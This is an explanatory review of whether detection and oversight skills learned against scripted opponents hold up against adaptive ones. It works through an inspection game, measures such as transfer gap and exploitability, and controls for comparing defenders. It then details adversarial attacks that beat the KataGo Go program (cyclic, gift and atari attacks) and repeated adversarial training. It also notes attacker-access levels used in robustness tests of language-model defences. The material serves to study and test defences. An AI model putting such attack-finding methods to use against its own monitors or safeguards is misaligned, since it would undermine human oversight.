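# Do oversight skills learned against scripted adversaries hold up against adaptive ones?

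## Fixed and adaptive opponents, and how to measure the difference

An oversight skill is the ability to catch, check or stop a party that stands to gain by evading oversight. These skills include detection, such as a malware scanner flagging a hostile file; verification, such as an arms inspector comparing a declared stockpile with what is in the warehouse; and response, such as a security team cutting a compromised machine off from the network. People and machine-learning systems both learn these skills through practice, which requires an opponent.

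Defenders usually train against a fixed, or scripted, opponent, whose way of acting does not change in response to the defender. Here "defender" means the detector, verifier, monitor or agent whose skill is in question. A fixed opponent may still act at random, provided the probabilities don't change. In use, defenders also meet adaptive adversaries, which change their behaviour after observing the defender, by learning, search or reasoning. Whether skills learned against scripted opponents hold up against adaptive ones matters in practice for systems as different as Go programs and network-defence agents, but results from these systems can be compared only if they are measured in comparable ways.

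### Why defenders train on scripts

Someone can write or record a scripted attack once and then run it thousands of times. Because the attack is the same every time, scoring is easy, since any difference between two defenders' results comes from what they did. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, started its ATT&CK Evaluations because security products were tested in different ways, which made the results hard to compare. Its staff imitate the known methods of real hacking groups against products that vendors submit. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* describes the tests as "measurable and repeatable". In a later round, MITRE put more weight on blocking and containing an intruder in real time, so the tests cover response as well as detection.

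Scripted attacks are also used to build defences. In MITRE's (2017) method, engineers build, test and refine their detection rules against an imitated adversary. *AttackMate* (2026), which describes a tool for automating attack scenarios, calls for imitated attacks to be automated, repeatable and indistinguishable from real adversary behaviour. These requirements can conflict, because a real intruder who is blocked tries something else, and a replay that did the same would no longer repeat the same test.

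Some scripts are simpler than their users think. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a test bed in which a team of learning agents fights an enemy army in a video game, describes the enemy as the game's built-in AI, running "carefully handcrafted non-learned heuristics". *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight copy of the test bed, reports that when the enemy's difficulty level was changed and the random seed held constant, the rewards agreed to at least the tenth decimal place. It concludes that the built-in AI issues no orders at all. The enemy units follow a single fixed order from the scenario file, to advance on a point and attack.

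Opponents range from a single script to an attacker that adapts to the particular defender it faces. The first step up from a single script is a set of several scripts. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, keeps the combat scenario fixed and varies only how the enemy units behave. The next step is a learned attacker that has been frozen, so it no longer updates. *StarCraft+* (2025) covers most of this range in one benchmark, with built-in bots, mixtures of frozen trained models, and opponents that keep learning.

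An opponent's strength is separate from its adaptiveness. A weak attacker that tries a new trick after each failure is adaptive, while a champion whose strategy is frozen is fixed. In online learning theory, *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction between an "oblivious" adversary, which ignores the player's actions, and an adaptive one. It also describes intermediate adversaries that react only to the player's last *m* actions.

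### An inspection game

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the game theory of verification back to arms-control work in the 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as one in which an inspector verifies that another party keeps to a legal obligation, such as a treaty, that the party may have an interest in breaking. The mathematics assumes that any violation is strategic. A very small game of this type can define every quantity needed to measure a defender.

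An inspector can check one of two sites, A or B, and an attacker attacks one of them. An attack on the checked site costs nothing. An unchecked attack costs 3 at site A and 1 at site B. Let *p* be the probability that the inspector checks A, and *q* the probability that the attacker goes for A. The attacker gets through at A when the inspector is at B, and the other way round, so the average loss is

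L(p, q) = 3q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p.

Suppose the inspector trains against a script that attacks A 90% of the time. With *q* = 0.9, the loss is 2.7 − 2.6*p*, which falls as *p* rises, so training drives the inspector to *p* = 1. It then always checks A and loses 0.1 on average. This is the *best response* to the script, meaning the policy that does best against that given opponent policy. An adaptive attacker notices that the inspector never checks B and attacks there instead, which raises the loss to 1. The *transfer gap* is the difference between a defender's result against its training opponents and its result against an adaptive adversary. In this example, it is 0.9.

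The inspector can choose *p* to minimize the worst-case loss. An attacker who knows *p* will attack the site with the larger expected loss, so the worst case is the larger of 3(1 − p) and p. The first falls as *p* grows and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal: 3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 0.75 and a loss of 0.75. This is the *minimax value* of the game, the lowest loss that a defender can guarantee. An inspector who checks A 75% of the time loses 0.75 to both the adaptive attacker and the script (2.7 − 2.6 × 0.75). Preferences in this game are circular, because the attacker wants to avoid the inspector, who wants to find the attacker. The formulas for two-by-two games of this kind in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) give the same figures.

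The guarantee holds only if the attacker doesn't know today's draw, though they may know the odds. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) makes the same assumption about real guards, including those at Los Angeles airport. The defender commits to a randomised pattern of coverage, and the attacker observes that pattern before choosing a target.

A defender's *exploitability* is its loss against its best-responding opponent minus the loss the best possible defender would have against its own best-responding opponent. For the inspector who always checks A, this is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) uses the same definition but counts winnings instead of losses, so it subtracts the policy's worst-case result from the value of the game.

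The 0.9 transfer gap therefore has two parts. The rise from 0.1 to 0.75 accounts for 0.65, and no training could have prevented it, because an adaptive attacker can score at least 0.75 against any inspector. The low score of 0.1 reflected how predictable the script was. The remaining 0.25 is due to a fault in the inspector.

The table gives average losses for three inspection policies.

| Inspector's policy | Script: A 90% | Script: A 10% | Fixed mix: A 25% | Adaptive attacker | Exploitability |
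|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always check A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Check A 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Always check B | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 3 | 2.25 |

A transfer gap means little without the two results it is calculated from. Always checking B is by far the worst of the three policies, but its gap measured from the first script is only 0.3, a third of the gap for always checking A. The gap is small because the policy was already losing badly in training and could not do much worse.

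The column for the fixed 25% mix is included because that mix is the attacker's optimum. An attacker who goes for A a quarter of the time (q = 0.25) gains 0.75 on average whatever the inspector does, because the loss is 0.75(1 − p) + 0.75p, which is 0.75 for every *p*. The inspector gets the same score for the safe policy as for always checking B, so nothing in training favours the safe one unless the attacker is free to change its mix and exploit a bad inspector.

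### How defenders learn, and what the opponent does to the lesson

Most defenders in this field learn by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that chooses actions by following a rule, called a policy, and receives an observation from the environment after each action. The aim is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The opponent is part of the environment, so an agent trained against a scripted opponent learns a best response to that script, as the inspector did.

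In some games, training against a fixed opponent does no harm. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) prove in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that every game in which two players have the same role and opposite interests splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely transitive game, each player has a rating, and the result depends only on the difference between ratings. The same policy is therefore best against every opponent, so one fixed opponent is enough for training, though in practice a much weaker one may give almost no learning signal. The cyclic part is like rock-paper-scissors, where wins against some opponents come with losses against others. The inspection game gives its players different roles, so the theorem does not cover it directly, but it is plainly cyclic too.

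Self-play replaces the script with an opponent that also learns. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. Where attacker and defender have different jobs, each trains against the current version of the other. The inspection game shows how this can fail. The inspector checks A, so the attacker learns to go to B. The inspector learns to check B, the attacker goes back to A, the inspector follows, and both are where they started. Each step improved play against the current opponent, but the inspector never held the 75% policy. If each side instead responds to the average of the other's past play, the averages do settle on the minimax mixes in a two-player game with opposed interests.

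That is one reason to keep training against old opponents. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pursuing and evading drones play half their training episodes against the latest opponent and half against frozen earlier versions, weighted toward the versions that gave them trouble. This is a form of population-based training, which means training against many different opponents, often including past versions.

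Self-play scores can also hide a decline. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), the two learning agents' win rate against each other looked healthy while one of them lost the ability to beat a player that moved at random. Using a random opponent in 20% of the episodes prevented this decline.

Adversarial training means training a defender on attacks made to defeat it, once or in repeated rounds. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) argues that a learned attacker should find the defender's current blind spots more efficiently than people writing test cases by hand, but it does not measure this. The inspector is a counterexample to the simplest version, a single round of retraining. The adaptive attacker beat it by going to B. Retraining the inspector on that attack alone makes it always check B, which raises its exploitability from 0.25 to 2.25. Retraining it on an even blend of the new attack and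 the old script changes nothing, because the blend still goes to A 45% of the time and checking A is the best response whenever that figure is above 25%. Larger systems need not behave so abruptly, but it is always worth asking whether the attacks continued after retraining.

### Three reasons for a drop

When a defender does well in training and badly against an adaptive opponent, adaptation may not explain the whole difference. The opponent may simply be unlike the ones in training, it may be stronger against any defender, or it may have adapted to this particular one. A different control isolates each explanation.

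Poker gives an unusually clean example of a strategy tailored to one opponent losing to another that is different but neither strong nor adaptive. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) took seven existing programs for two-player Texas Hold'em, built an approximate best response to each, and played every response against all seven programs. The counter to a program named PsOpti4 beat it by 137 units a hand, where a unit is a thousandth of a small bet, but lost 227 units a hand to another program, A60. A60 did not adapt to its opponents, and it was a weak player. A general-purpose player close to equilibrium beat it by 93 units a hand, and a counter built for it won 2,170, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 750.

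The control for the effect of adaptation is a second scripted opponent, of about the same strength, that the defender did not face in training. If the defender loses as much to this opponent as to the adaptive attacker, adaptation explains little of the loss. The task should stay the same, which is the purpose of the design in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

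This kind of brittleness can be reduced with only a modest loss against the modelled opponent. Johanson and colleagues also computed counters on the assumption that the opponent follows the model only part of the time and otherwise plays whatever hurts the counter most. The PsOpti4 counter of this type won 85 a hand instead of 137, and it beat A60 by 39. The inspector faces a worse tradeoff, since removing its 0.25 of exploitability makes it do 0.65 worse against the script. Only an experiment can show how large the loss would be in a real system.

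The best precedent for an opponent that is harder for everyone comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two benchmarks, following the original recipes as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other. They split the drop into parts due to years of tuning that had fitted models to the old test images, a change in the kind of image, and chance. Chance could account for about a point either way on the larger new set. Fitting should have hurt the later, more heavily tuned models most, but they lost less than the earlier ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. An attacker that succeeds more often than the old script may likewise just be harder for everyone.

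The control here is a *reference defender* trained on the new opponent. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for testing models under changed conditions, explains the need for such a control with an example. A program that learns to find wheat heads in photographs from one region may do worse in another because the wheat there grows more densely. Measuring how much of the drop was avoidable requires a model trained on the new region. In the inspection game, if a script that attacks A 10% of the time replaces the one that attacks it 90% of the time, the inspector who always checks A loses 0.9, which is 0.8 more than before. A reference inspector trained on the new script always checks B and loses 0.3. So 0.2 of the rise comes from the new script being harder to defend against, and the other 0.6 comes from the inspector not having trained on it.

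This control can overstate how much loss was avoidable when the attacker is adaptive. If the attacker is frozen after moving to B and a reference inspector is trained on it, the reference loses nothing, so the entire loss of 1 appears avoidable. But if the attacker can move again, the same reference loses 3. The proper reference is a defender whose attacker may move again, and its proper benchmark is the minimax value. Nobody can compute that value for most large systems, so a practical but imperfect substitute is a reference defender that has been through repeated rounds of attack.

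To find out whether the defender has a weakness of its own, researchers freeze it after training and train a new attacker, called a *fresh adversary*, against it. Because the defender no longer changes, this is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with one learner. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does this for Solly, a program that learned Liar's Poker by self-play, by training new agents solely to beat a frozen copy. A fresh adversary's high score can reflect both its fit to this particular defender and its general strength. To separate the two, researchers can train a second attacker against a different defender, using the same method and budget, and then test it on this one. The first attacker's advantage over the second is due to fit.

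Recorded attacks cannot replace a fresh adversary, because a recording doesn't show what the attacker would have done had the defender acted differently. Arora and colleagues give an example in which a player earns ½ for repeating the action of the last two rounds, 1 for switching after two equal actions, and 0 whenever the last two actions differed. A player who repeats one action forever earns ½ a round, and no strategy does better in the long run. Yet when each round is checked against the record, switching appears to earn 1 every time, because the check leaves out the 0 that follows a switch.

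Freshly trained adversaries can also understate how exploitable a player is. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) points out that a trained exploiter is not an exact best response, so its score is only a lower bound on exploitability. Timbers and colleagues tested their trained attacker on deliberately weak poker players whose exploitability was known. Against a player that acts at random, it found 99% of the known exploitability, while an older hand-designed attack found 65%. Against one that always calls, the trained attacker found 69% and the older attack 99%. Either attacker alone would have underestimated one player's exploitability by about a third.

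### Access and budget

The same inspector can lose 0.1 or 1 depending on what the attacker is allowed to see and how many attempts it gets. An attacker with one attempt and no view of the inspection schedule can only guess, and may guess A. With a second attempt or a look at the schedule, it goes to B. A result therefore has to state these conditions before it can be used to judge the defender.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the customary scale of attacker access. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the replies, a grey-box attacker knows part of the design, and a white-box attacker has full access, including to the model's internal parameters. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) subdivides the black box according to whether the attacker sees the model's numerical scores or only its final output. Attackers also differ in what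 they know about the defence. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), the attacker never sees the model's parameters or the defence's configuration. In the "static" setting it also does not know which defence is in place, while in the "adaptive" setting it does and writes its attacks accordingly. According to the paper, only the adaptive setting can support a claim of robustness.

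An attacker's budget covers queries, computing power and time, and researchers disagree somewhat about how much to allow. *The Attacker Moves Second* gives its attackers ample computing power because it aims to learn whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. This follows a convention that security researchers trace to Kerckhoffs in 1883. Timbers and colleagues see a use for measuring how hard a defence is to break. By the formal definition, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, but the two differ in how much training an attacker needs to beat them. For oversight, the effort an attack takes often matters a good deal, since an intruder may not get a thousand undetected attempts. The most informative report gives the defender's loss at several budgets, up to the largest the tester can provide.

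The number of attempts an attacker is allowed also changes the meaning of the most common statistic, the attack success rate. Some researchers report the share of attempts that succeed, and others report the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success and the attacker gets 100 attempts per case, the expected rate is 5% by the first measure and more than 99% by the second.

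## Go programs trained against a known winning trick

Researchers have found an attack on a Go program, trained defenders against it, and then trained new adversaries against the finished defenders. Most of this work uses KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than human players. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, chose Go because it ought to favour the defender. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, and because Go is inherently adversarial, playing well should not conflict with being hard to exploit.

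In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones never move once placed. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is captured and comes off the board.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. For any position, its neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. Before moving, KataGo uses the network to explore possible continuations one position at a time. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches per move, and more visits make it stronger but slower. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that at 4,096 visits, the 2022 version was already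 much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary using a method they call *victim-play*, in which it plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learns only from its own moves, not from both sides' moves as in self-play, because the aim is to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary searches ahead, it predicts KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network. This requires grey-box access, which here means the attacker can run the network on any position but cannot read its parameters. The adversary began with random play and would have lost every game to the full program, so it trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and finally against versions that searched more.

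The first adversary Wang and colleagues trained this way won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule to KataGo against early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the patched program and got an adversary with a completely different attack.

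The new attack leads KataGo to build a *cyclic group*, a ring-shaped chain of stones, around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. A human player would end the danger by capturing the stones inside the ring, which have few liberties, but KataGo misses this. For most of the game, its network estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

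With this attack, the adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits. It loses to human amateurs, so the defender's drop in performance can't be explained by the new opponent being harder for everyone. After studying the adversary's games, Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, exploited the same weakness to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

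David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in a comment on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods. To count the liberties of a large group, it may have learned a simple rule that passes counts from each stone to its neighbours. Wu reckoned that such a rule would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. The rule can fail on a ring of stones, because a count passed round the loop returns to its starting point and can be added again. Wu was more than 70% confident in the broader claim that the problem comes from this type of network combined with a shortage of examples.

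Wang and colleagues found some support for this inside the network. They compared pairs of positions that differed by one stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The network's internal signals were similar up to the 25th layer and then diverged sharply in a few channels of the 26th. Later training on cyclic positions changed the same channels.

### Training on hand-made positions

Wu responded by adding the missing examples to KataGo's training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-written positions with a cyclic attack already under way. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found more configurations. This is a form of adversarial training, though KataGo trained on positions from the attack rather than in games against the attacker itself.

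The training worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a KataGo that searched only 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks for about 1,155 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor). Its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, and it still won with cyclic groups, built in a slightly different way.

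Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise on later networks, which had received more than twice as much of this training. They report that fine-tuning the old adversary raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the compute spent on the defence. The 92% presumably comes from a fairly low search setting, since they list 65% against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 75% against the May 2024 network.

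Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. To encourage exploration, they started one adversary from an early stage of the original training run, before it had discovered cyclic groups. It learned the *gift attack*, in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. This line of play depends on KataGo capturing one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group that the adversary had apparently lost comes back to life. The adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which the researchers consider that network superhuman. Training the adversary took 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

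Wu described what he found about the gift attack in a comment under *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research for general readers. The shape involved is common in real games, where it is usually harmless because the stones were played in a different order and the repetition rule doesn't matter. When he changed the repetition rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. His best guess was that the network had overgeneralised from the many games in which the rule makes no difference.

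In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new adversaries to KataGo's training. Against the network of May 2024, the gift adversary's win rate fell from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the newer cyclic adversary's fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary that Wang's team had fine-tuned in 2023 against the May 2024 network for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the roughly 41,500 that had gone into KataGo by then. It learned to build a bigger, more oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits, compared with 3% for the cyclic adversary whose positions KataGo had trained on.

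### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A defender that has learned to stop one attack might become robust if it keeps training against new ones. To test this, Tseng and colleagues started again from the 2022 version of KataGo and trained the defender and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, they first froze the latest adversary and trained the defender, which played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself to maintain its ordinary skill. Then they froze the defender and trained the adversary to beat it.

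In each round, the defender soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, and the final version beat all the earlier adversaries. But the ninth adversary, which no defender had trained against, won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

The ninth adversary had already trained extensively against this defender's predecessors. For a more independent test, Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary from the same early, pre-cyclic stage that had produced the gift attack, without access to the defenders from the intermediate rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with just under 5% of the compute used to train the defender. It also found a cyclic attack. They named it the *atari adversary* because it leaves so many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent could capture them on the next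 move. KataGo could have saved itself by capturing almost any of them.

The final defender lost about 3% of its training games against the eighth adversary at 300 visits. It lost 81% of its games against the fresh adversary, a transfer gap of about 78 percentage points, even though it searched more. Almost all of this gap was avoidable, unlike most of the gap in the inspection game. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur could find the right reply to these attacks virtually every time.

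The "under 5%" figure is a share of the defender's total compute, most of which went into learning to play Go. Of the 28,296 GPU-days, 21,681 were used to train the original KataGo. The other 6,615 went into hardening it, nearly all to train the adversaries it practised against. Training the fresh adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, about a fifth of the compute used for hardening. That still favours the attacker, but by a factor of about five instead of twenty.

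The hardening also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The original 2022 version won 66% of its games against the final defender when both searched with 4,096 visits.

### Why each round looked like a success

Each new defender beat the latest adversary and all the earlier ones, which looked like steady progress. But the pool of recent games it learned from was large enough to hold the games from every earlier round, so the old adversaries' attacks were still in its training data.

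The attacks changed from round to round. One adversary kept a very large group inside the ring, and others a small one. Some set up the inner group early and let KataGo surround it, while others claimed territory first and let KataGo come in. Two later adversaries relied on *kos*, spots where the players can capture single stones back and forth. These differences hardly matter to a human, since someone who knows how to beat one cyclic attack almost certainly knows how to beat them all. KataGo learned to handle each variant without learning the lesson common to all of them, that a ring of stones can be captured like any other group.

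The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against their defenders when those defenders used 16 or more search visits. If the experiment had stopped after eight rounds, the defenders would have seemed to be growing more robust. But the ninth adversary, which trained for longer than most, beat every defender in the series. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries had got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked.

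### A different kind of network

The third defence addressed Wu's explanation that convolutional networks misread rings because they work from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a type of network that might avoid this mistake because it can directly compare any part of the board with any other. They estimated that it played at the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

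The transformer had the same weakness. The original adversary, which had not trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, a small share but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. After fine-tuning against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Wang and colleagues had seen similarly low rates when their adversary, without further training, played two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These results come close to the control in which an attacker trained on one defender is tested on another. All these programs share part of the weakness, but the very high win rates come from training the adversary against a particular program.

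So convolution alone was not the cause, though Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer might do better. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against an opponent that plays as it does. In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, Wu also stresses the training data, saying that self-play covers normal fights between large groups fairly well but rarely produces rings, and that what the network learns from the normal fights does not carry over to rings.

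The table lists the main results from Tseng and colleagues. The last column gives the attacker's training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the defender's.

| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10,000,000 | 72% | 10% |
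| KataGo December 2023, hand-made positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo December 2023, hand-made positions | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo December 2023, hand-made positions | Fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo May 2024, more positions | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo May 2024, more positions | Fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
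| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh (atari) | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wang and colleagues estimated that the adversary in the first two rows used 14% of KataGo's compute, and the 10% shown there is a later estimate. The 467% in the last row is high mostly because the transformer received only 563 GPU-days of training, a small fraction of KataGo's. The fine-tuning took about 400 GPU-days.

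### How much protection the defences gave

Formal exploitability is a blunt measure for a game like Go. Tseng and colleagues propose three other definitions of a robust program.

A program has *human robustness* if its games contain no point at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over for a few moves without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better. None of the defended programs meets this standard, because an amateur could have taken over and captured the stones inside the ring.

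*Training-compute robustness* is the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games while using no more compute per move than the program itself. For a share of one half, it cannot exceed the compute used to train the program, because repeating that training produces an equal opponent, which wins half the time. Each successful attack that takes less compute to train lowers this upper bound. Experiments cannot establish a lower bound, because an attack that takes even less compute may always be found.

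By this standard, the nine rounds helped. Among the attacks Tseng and colleagues list that win at least half their games at 4,096 visits, the one needing the least compute took 10% as much as training the defender before the defence, and 26% after it. Much of the 26% was spent on beating earlier defenders, so a more direct attack might need less. For KataGo's own networks, trained on hand-made positions, the figure was 9% in May 2024. The attack took more compute than before, about 3,700 GPU-days instead of 2,200, but the compute used to train KataGo had grown faster.

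*Inference-compute robustness* is the rate at which a program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program searches more on each move. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the program's win rate rises against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. Against the strongest cyclic adversaries, all the defended programs improve more slowly than that. They do fairly well against the gift and atari adversaries. The atari adversary's win rate drops from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, and that of another new adversary, trained from the original cyclic one, drops from 91% to 5%.

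A user who can run 4,096 visits therefore gets real protection from both fresh adversaries trained against the nine-round defender. That protection may not hold against a more persistent attacker. The atari adversary's progress had stalled when its training ended, but the original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked at high search. The ninth-round adversary trained against at most 512 visits and still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

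### Whether more varied attacks would have helped

Nine rounds were arguably a poor test of adversarial training, because every adversary in the series descended from the same original attack. Wu's comment under *Beyond the Board* partly supports this objection. He lists ways cyclic fights can differ, such as the size of the ring, whether it encloses safe space of its own, and whether the group inside is alive, and says the number of combinations is enormous. Ten such features with two options each would already give 1,024 kinds of fight. Once an adversary wins with one kind, its training doesn't reward finding others, so each round exposed the defender to only one or two.

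The fresh adversaries narrow the objection. Both of those trained against the nine-round defender won with cyclic groups, although one started from a stage before the cyclic attack existed. So the defence failed within the family of attacks it had trained on, and it lacked, first of all, variety within that family. KataGo's own training offers a little evidence on whether such variety helps. For well over a year, it drew on positions from several adversaries and from players around the world, and 293 GPU-days of further training still produced an adversary that beat KataGo. But those positions made up only a small share of its games, less than 1%.

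Tseng and colleagues are fairly hopeful about training on larger collections of attacks. Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, the defender's training took 282 GPU-days and the adversaries' took 5,114, about 18 times as much. If attacks could be generated with much less compute, the defender could train on hundreds of variants instead of nine. It is unknown whether it would then learn to recognize rings in general or only a larger number of specific rings. A human beginner needs a few examples at most, so even if this training succeeded, it would do so by covering the attacks, not by giving the defender a human-like understanding of them.

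They also suggest training methods that maintain many strategies at once and defences that keep updating while attackers are still learning. The best-known example of the first is league training, where a program trains against a population of opponents. The second would change the contest, because victim-play relies on a frozen copy of the defender.

### Work since 2024

The most encouraging later result comes from a 2025 conference paper by Ju, Wu and colleagues. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* compares a network that interleaves convolutional and transformer layers with a purely convolutional network of the same depth, both trained on a million games between strong human players. Each network played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, starting from 24 openings in which a ring was already forming. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of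 its games, and the mixed network lost 23.91%.

The mixed network clearly reads these positions better, even though it did not train against the attack. But the adversary was fixed and had been built to beat KataGo. The pure vision transformer lost only 2.5% of its games to the same adversary, until fine-tuning the adversary raised that figure to 78%. The percentages from the two tests can't be compared directly, because the vision transformer's games did not begin with a ring on the board. Still, the vision transformer's losses show that a network can resist an old attacker and remain vulnerable to an adapted one. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary, and they leave other adversarial strategies to future work.

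KataGo has since changed its design. According to its training site, the project uploaded the first transformer networks to its main run in August 2026 and prepared to switch self-play to them, after finding them stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against a freshly trained adversary. That same month, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that the best Go programs can now be beaten by playing like a fool, with messy moves that draw the program along until it collapses. The report, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), names AlphaGo, which once beat him easily, but does not say which of today's programs he had in mind. His account of weak programs that taught people how to beat strong ones closely resembles the work from 2022 and 2023, but it is at most a hint that the weakness persists.

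KataGo's published ratings cannot settle the question either. The site uses a variety of networks in its rating games to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but all of them are KataGo networks, and none was trained to beat the others by building rings.

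## Game and robot agents trained against populations of opponents

In the nine-round Go experiment, the defender faced one new adversary at a time, and every adversary descended from the same attack. Researchers working on video games, card games and simulated robots have instead trained agents against many opponents, keeping the old ones in the pool. They hope that an agent trained this way will also cope with opponents it has never met.

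### Agents that depend on their training partners

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far an agent's skill depends on the particular agent it learned alongside. Two agents learned together in a small grid world, each treating the other as part of its environment. The researchers repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run. If D is the average total reward of pairs that trained together and O is the average for pairs from different runs, the proportional loss is

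R = (D − O) / D.

They call the effect *joint policy correlation*. In laser tag, where an agent scores by tagging the other with a light beam, pairs that had trained together scored 30.44 on the smallest map and mixed pairs scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On the largest map, where the agents see less of the game, the loss was 71.7%. In two other games, collecting apples and walking to a destination, the loss was only 0.3% and 2.2%, presumably because neither agent needs to react much to the other.

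The unfamiliar partner came from the same training recipe, so there is no reason to think it was stronger, and it was frozen, so it could not adapt. An agent can evidently lose most of its score just because its partner is unfamiliar. But the score adds up both players' tags, so a lower total may mean the agents tagged each other less often, rather than that one beat the other.

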